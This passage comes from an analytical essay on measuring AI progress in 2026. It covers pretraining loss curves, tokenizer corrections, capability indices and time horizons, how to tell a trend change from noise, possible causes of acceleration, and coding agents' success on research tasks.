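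METR proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, which Techkoll summarises. METR observes that neither the ECI nor its own capability index, the MCI, has a break that matches the one in the loss. It suggests that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that uses them well can write a long chain of reasoning, check it and correct it, which raises its benchmark scores even if its next-token predictions barely improve. Both indices reward this skill because they let models use output tokens flexibly.

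On this account, OpenAI's models first improved mainly at using output tokens, then mainly at prediction, while the indices showed fairly steady progress throughout. METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its full reports and doesn't necessarily represent the whole organisation's view.

This explanation requires gains from the use of output tokens to have slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. The timing could be a coincidence, but it would also occur if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from output-token use to pretraining. If the explanation is right, scores should have started rising faster in 2026 on tests where models must answer without written reasoning. OpenAI found that its models can do more such tasks as loss falls, which is consistent with this prediction but does not establish when the change began.

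The number of ECI points gained per unit of loss has also changed, so a model's ECI can't yet be predicted reliably from its pretraining loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI rose by 8.8 points, or about 3 points for each 0.01 of loss. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.115 and the ECI rose by about 15 points, or only 1.3 points for each 0.01. OpenAI expects the opposite trend near the floor. The models may not be close enough to it yet, or the largest gains may be in abilities that the ECI hardly tests, such as solving open problems in mathematics.

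### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

Loss per token depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 800. If the models predict the file equally well, their total loss is the same, but the second model's loss per token is 25% higher because the total is divided among fewer tokens.

Developers can correct for this by reporting bits per byte, which measures loss against the length of the original text:

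bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

If the file has 4,000 bytes, a loss of 0.80 with the first tokenizer and a loss of 1.00 with the second both equal 0.29 bits per byte.

The problem may affect OpenAI's own series. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k for GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for the switch. o200k has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens are probably longer on average. If it divides code into 3% fewer tokens, the switch alone would raise a loss of 0.91 by about 0.03, which is more than the loss fell in a year at the old rate.

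Some of the flat stretch before 2026 would then be an artefact. Correcting for it would make the earlier decline steeper and reduce METR's factor of 7 to roughly 5. The fall in 2026 would remain, as long as OpenAI has kept the same tokenizer since GPT-4o.

Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text, with permission, and the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI division, reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol came out in July, so by this measure Microsoft's pretraining was about four months behind OpenAI's released models in November. With α at 0.15, MAI-2 Base and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in effective compute by a factor of 1.6 if the floor is 0, and 3.8 if the floor is 0.5.

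Suleyman called this access to OpenAI's test set a special case. Other companies would need a shared test set, and he suggested that they report bits per byte. The result also covers only Microsoft's base model, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 show that a base model's results can reveal little about the finished product.

Losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data, even when the evaluation text and tokenizer are the same. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, whether or not it is better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) did not use loss to compare training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Instead, they trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

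At 10^19 FLOP, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. Frontier runs use millions of times as much compute, so the proportions may differ there. But if much of OpenAI's recent progress also came from data, the multiplier an analyst derives from its loss depends on how closely the new data resembles the company's code. The gain on ordinary prose could be smaller.

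A test set of OpenAI code might also put Microsoft at a disadvantage. OpenAI keeps the snapshot out of training, but other text it trains on may reflect the company's habits and internal tools. If so, MAI-2 Base could be somewhat better in general than 0.819 indicates.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports the concern, doubts it but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shape, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect them all. Gradual changes in training data are a more plausible cause. For instance, if the snapshot contains code that OpenAI's models wrote, newer models trained on similar code would predict it better.

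Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check because it comes from a different company and dataset. After Kaplan published it, METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The absolute loss levels cannot be compared because the test texts differ.

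Anthropic's acceleration is weak, judging by the values that 机器之心 gives. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a loss of 0.237, which makes the rate over those seven months 0.022 a year. The rate roughly doubles, to 0.043, only if Anthropic's best unreleased model, at 0.225, is used as the endpoint instead. The lower rate is the fairer comparison because METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its fit. However, starting from Mythos Preview may understate the change, since that model was already a large step forward.

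## How to tell a new trajectory from a single jump

When a developer's internal measure puts a new model above the public trend line, the conclusion that the model starts a new trajectory rests on four premises: the internal and public scales are comparable, the gap exceeds the noise, the gap will persist or grow, and the index reflects general ability. The cases from 2026 support some of these premises much better than others.

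### Comparable scales

On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, it was only about 1.5 points above the frontier trend, because Anthropic had been behind the leaders. The larger figure describes Anthropic's progress. Judging whether the whole field has sped up requires comparing the model with the frontier trend.

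OpenAI's loss record and the public trend have no common scale. After February 2026, loss fell about seven times as fast as before, while the company's public index scores rose roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. Internal and public measures are most comparable in the case of the AECI and the ECI, which agree to within 2 points on the models they share, but the two indices can still differ by almost 4 points on the gap between two models.

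*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals, which is a problem even within a single index. Each additional degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 131 on the ECI is the same gain in ability as going from 160 to 161. The index could rank every model correctly and still make a steady trend look like an accelerating one.

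On the ECI, the spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch uses by convention. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. He considers this a fairly minor problem, because the choice of curve barely changes the broad picture.

The bigger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Scores on these benchmarks also rise more steeply with ability, with slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. Part of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from testers starting to measure what the new models did best.

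METR's time horizon may have the same flaw. METR joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and Lewis finds that the trend steepens at about the point where models move from one set to the other. If so, the ECI and the time horizon agree because they share a distortion. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such join, shows no acceleration. Lewis calls this argument far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks may really be steeper and the index may have corrected for that properly.

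The time horizon at least has a natural unit, but treating minutes as a linear measure of capability gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so by that measure a single update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined.

Even if an index's scale is uneven, we can tell which of two companies is improving faster by comparing how long each takes to cover the same range of scores. OpenAI's best public score went from 147.1 to 155.1 in eight months of 2025. Anthropic's went from 146.9 to 155.0 between September 2025 and early February 2026, in a little over half the time. An uneven scale can't explain that difference, but errors of a few points in the scores could account for some of it, and a follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover.

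A slope ratio is more sensitive to errors in the scale's spacing, because it compares a company's pace over one part of the scale with its pace over another. The spacing at the very top can't be checked, because no earlier company has reached that part of the scale.

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative. Money has equal intervals and a true zero, but an apparent acceleration in revenue can still have another explanation. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's own growth did.

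### A gap larger than the noise

Time-horizon estimates for the strongest models are too noisy to establish a modest gap. The journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

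Index scores are more precise. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent record-holders extend about 3 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 1.8. Models also scatter around the trend because some really are unusually good or bad for their release date. If that scatter is equally large, the combined standard deviation is about 2.5 points, and about 1% of models would have a lead over the trend of 5.8 points or more by chance.

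However, people look at each new record and discuss the surprising ones rather than picking a model at random. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. Across 17 models, the chance that at least one would land 5.8 points above a steady trend is about 16%.

Luck also probably accounts for part of a standout model's measured lead. If measurement error and real scatter are equally large, the best estimate of the model's true lead is half the measured lead, or 2.9 points.

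Separate evidence makes luck a less likely explanation for Mythos Preview's jump. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks at about 4 hours. That is below the roughly 6 hours Todd predicted from Anthropic's index, but well above the hour and a half that ordinary progress would have given. METR chose those tasks itself, so the jump was probably more than an accident of Anthropic's benchmarks.

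Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores can make noise look like acceleration. Suppose progress is steady at 14 points a year, models come out every two months, and their scores scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If an analyst places the breakpoint two months before a model's release, a score 2.3 points above the line gives a slope ratio of 2. About 18% of models would score that high by chance. Over eight releases, the chance that at least one seems to double the pace is almost 80%.

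Ho and colleagues proposed their method partly to detect an acceleration caused by automated research, and it worked reliably on simulated data. With real data, the analyst also has to avoid choosing the breakpoint because of a surprising score. The cleanest solution is to fix the breakpoint and judge it only by models released later. METR's breakpoint of October 2025 comes close to this standard because Anthropic, when it published its first ratios in April, had already tried a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

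### A gap that persists or grows

Later models' scores are the best way to tell a jump from a change of slope. A model might score 5.8 points above a trend that rises 14 points a year. If the score was luck, the next models should fall back to the trend line. After a level jump, they should stay 5.8 points above it. If the slope has doubled, the gap should grow by another 14 points a year, or about 5.8 points in five months.

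| Months after the first model | Gap if it was luck | Gap after a level jump | Gap with a doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.8 | 17.5 |

An analyst trying to tell a jump from a doubled slope after five months could set the cut-off at 8.7 points, midway between the two predictions. If the error in each model's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the analyst would be wrong about one time in five. Waiting ten months, and again using the midpoint, reduces this to one in twenty. Testing four models at five months instead of one helps much less, because the error in the first model's score affects every comparison.

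If the first model's true lead was only 2.9 points, a doubled slope would bring the gap to 8.7 points after five months, which is exactly the cut-off. The analyst would then miss a real doubling about half the time. So a lucky early score can make progress seem to speed up at first and then slow down.

Epoch's scores for Claude allow the same test with real models. In June, Fable 5 was 4.4 points above the line through Claude's earlier scores, which rises by 14.3 points a year. Five months later, Anthropic's best model would still have been 4.4 points above the line after a single jump, or 10.4 points above it if the slope had doubled. Fable 5.2's published score was about 10 points above the line, which fits a doubled slope. But if 3 of those points come from changes to Epoch's scale, it was about 7 points above, slightly closer to the prediction for a jump.

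Anthropic's internal index gives a clearer result. METR's estimate of 1.9 implies a gap of about 7 points after six months and 14 after a year, so the lead kept growing after Mythos Preview. However, the newest scores are the least certain because the models are close to the maximum score on the tests used to calculate them.

Telling a new trajectory from a single jump can take a long time, as it did when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI found both a jump and a faster slope, but in the first five or six months reasoning models' lead over other models grew by only 3.6 points, which noise could easily have produced. The change in slope became convincing only after many more releases.

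### Rival causes

The cause of a gap matters because it determines what should happen next. Several causes can also act at once.

| Cause | What should happen to the gap | Data that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | It stays about the same unless runs keep growing unusually fast | Training compute and size of each model, and scores of smaller models trained with the same methods |
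| Catching up | It stops growing when the company reaches the frontier | Scores of competing companies' models on the same index |
| Release timing | It shrinks when all models are dated at the same stage | The date on which training finished for each model |
| Choice of benchmarks | It shrinks on other tests | Scores on tests that the developer neither chose nor tracked |
| More computation per answer | It shrinks when models have equal budgets | Scores at the same number of tokens or the same cost |
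| AI-assisted research | It grows, and faster as the models improve | Controlled trials of research teams with and without AI |

Release timing can affect the size of a model's lead. The median top model held first place on the ECI for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. At 14 points a year, a seven-week release delay equals 1.9 points, a third of Mythos Preview's lead.

Using more computation per answer can raise scores for a while, but a developer can't keep multiplying that expense indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons* mentions this as a possible reason for temporarily faster growth in time horizons. It also says that the 80% horizon seems to have stagnated after GPT-4, risen rapidly because of reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope after o3.

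In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Matheus Popst argues more broadly that the acceleration is temporary, because developers are scaling up methods that started from a very low base and will become much more expensive. Popst adds that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help, so AI assistance can't have caused that earlier acceleration. It could still have caused the 2026 acceleration.

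The size of the staff speedup helps to judge this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a simple model in which two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs:

progress multiplier = (2/3)·L^0.55 + 1/3

Here L is how many times faster employees work, with compute for experiments held fixed. An L of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, the estimate mentioned earlier. But the essay's guess for L with Mythos Preview is only about 1.55, which makes progress about 1.18 times as fast. That would add 2.5 index points a year to a trend of 14 points a year, so a lead of 5.8 points would take more than two years to build. AI assistance probably wasn't the main cause of the jump in April.

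By October, AI assistance was a more plausible cause. METR's central figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, enough to add 5.8 points in seven months. Redwood Research also criticises Anthropic for being reassured that only older, weaker models could have helped build Mythos Preview, since if weak models had already caused a large speedup, stronger ones should cause a larger one.

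Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because that finding did not cover spending on staff or experiments.

OpenAI's records have the same ambiguity. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that the number of experiments per researcher was higher than at any time since January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but available compute had also grown a lot.

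Another clue is where the ideas behind a model came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said Codex had supplied key insights. This suggests that AI's role grew during 2026, though the researchers' recollections can't show how much later or weaker GPT-6.2 Astra would have been without AI's help.

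### What a close match shows

When an internal measure closely matches the public trend, nothing unusual seems to be happening. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's own version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024. The 17% difference is well within what noise could explain.

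As with Anthropic's index, the two figures agree partly because they come from the same kind of index and probably share many benchmarks. OpenAI's models also set many of the records that determine Epoch's line.

An average can also hide a recent change. Nine months at 14 points a year followed by six months at 20 average exactly 16.4, the same as steady progress at that rate. To show which occurred, OpenAI would need to publish the scores and dates of the individual models.

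Two indices can agree because models already score near the maximum on their tests, so neither index measures further improvement. Internal indices avoid this problem only if the developer keeps adding harder tests.

If both indices cover only released models, they will agree about those models and miss whatever the company has built since. At Anthropic, adding unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from 1.7 to 1.9. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's loss record as a whole showed a sharp break, while its capability index looked almost normal. The close match between the two indices is evidence against a very large change in the released models' benchmark scores, but weak evidence that OpenAI's research was continuing at its old pace.

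### Ability on tests and in real work

Even a lasting acceleration on an index may exaggerate progress on the work people want done. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and ordinary work. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong if these differences reduce performance by a fixed factor, because the measured growth rate would still be right even though the level was wrong.

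OpenAI has published some of the best data on this question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November follow-up to its September report, estimates how often coding agents complete researchers' tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds broader averages of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In the September report, which also counted tasks done with human help, more than half of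 the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

Naam's case against METR's curve rests on these data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind. Naam estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown more slowly than METR's trend.

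Part of the gap in level comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses the time taken by skilled people who are new to the material, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. But dividing them by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or only seven to nine months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months.

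Naam's finding about growth is more serious, because a constant factor can't explain it. However, it depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two rows of OpenAI's table, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
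| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Estimating the 80% horizon also requires extending that curve far below two hours, so small errors change the estimate a lot. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

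The best reply to Naam is that success on real tasks rose about as much as expected from the index. At 16.4 points a year, OpenAI's index would have risen 9.6 points between March and October. Over the same months, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. A benchmark with a slope of 0.11 to 0.13 would show the same improvement. Those slopes fall between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, so success on OpenAI's internal work rose with the index about as it would on a fairly ordinary benchmark.

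This reply supports the index as a measure of direction and rough pace in AI research, but 80% reliability matters if nobody will check the work. OpenAI also warns that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they handed over harder work as the agents got better. OpenAI could separate this effect from model improvement by giving old and new models the same sample of past requests. The published success rates begin only in 2026, so they can't show whether progress in real work is faster than before.
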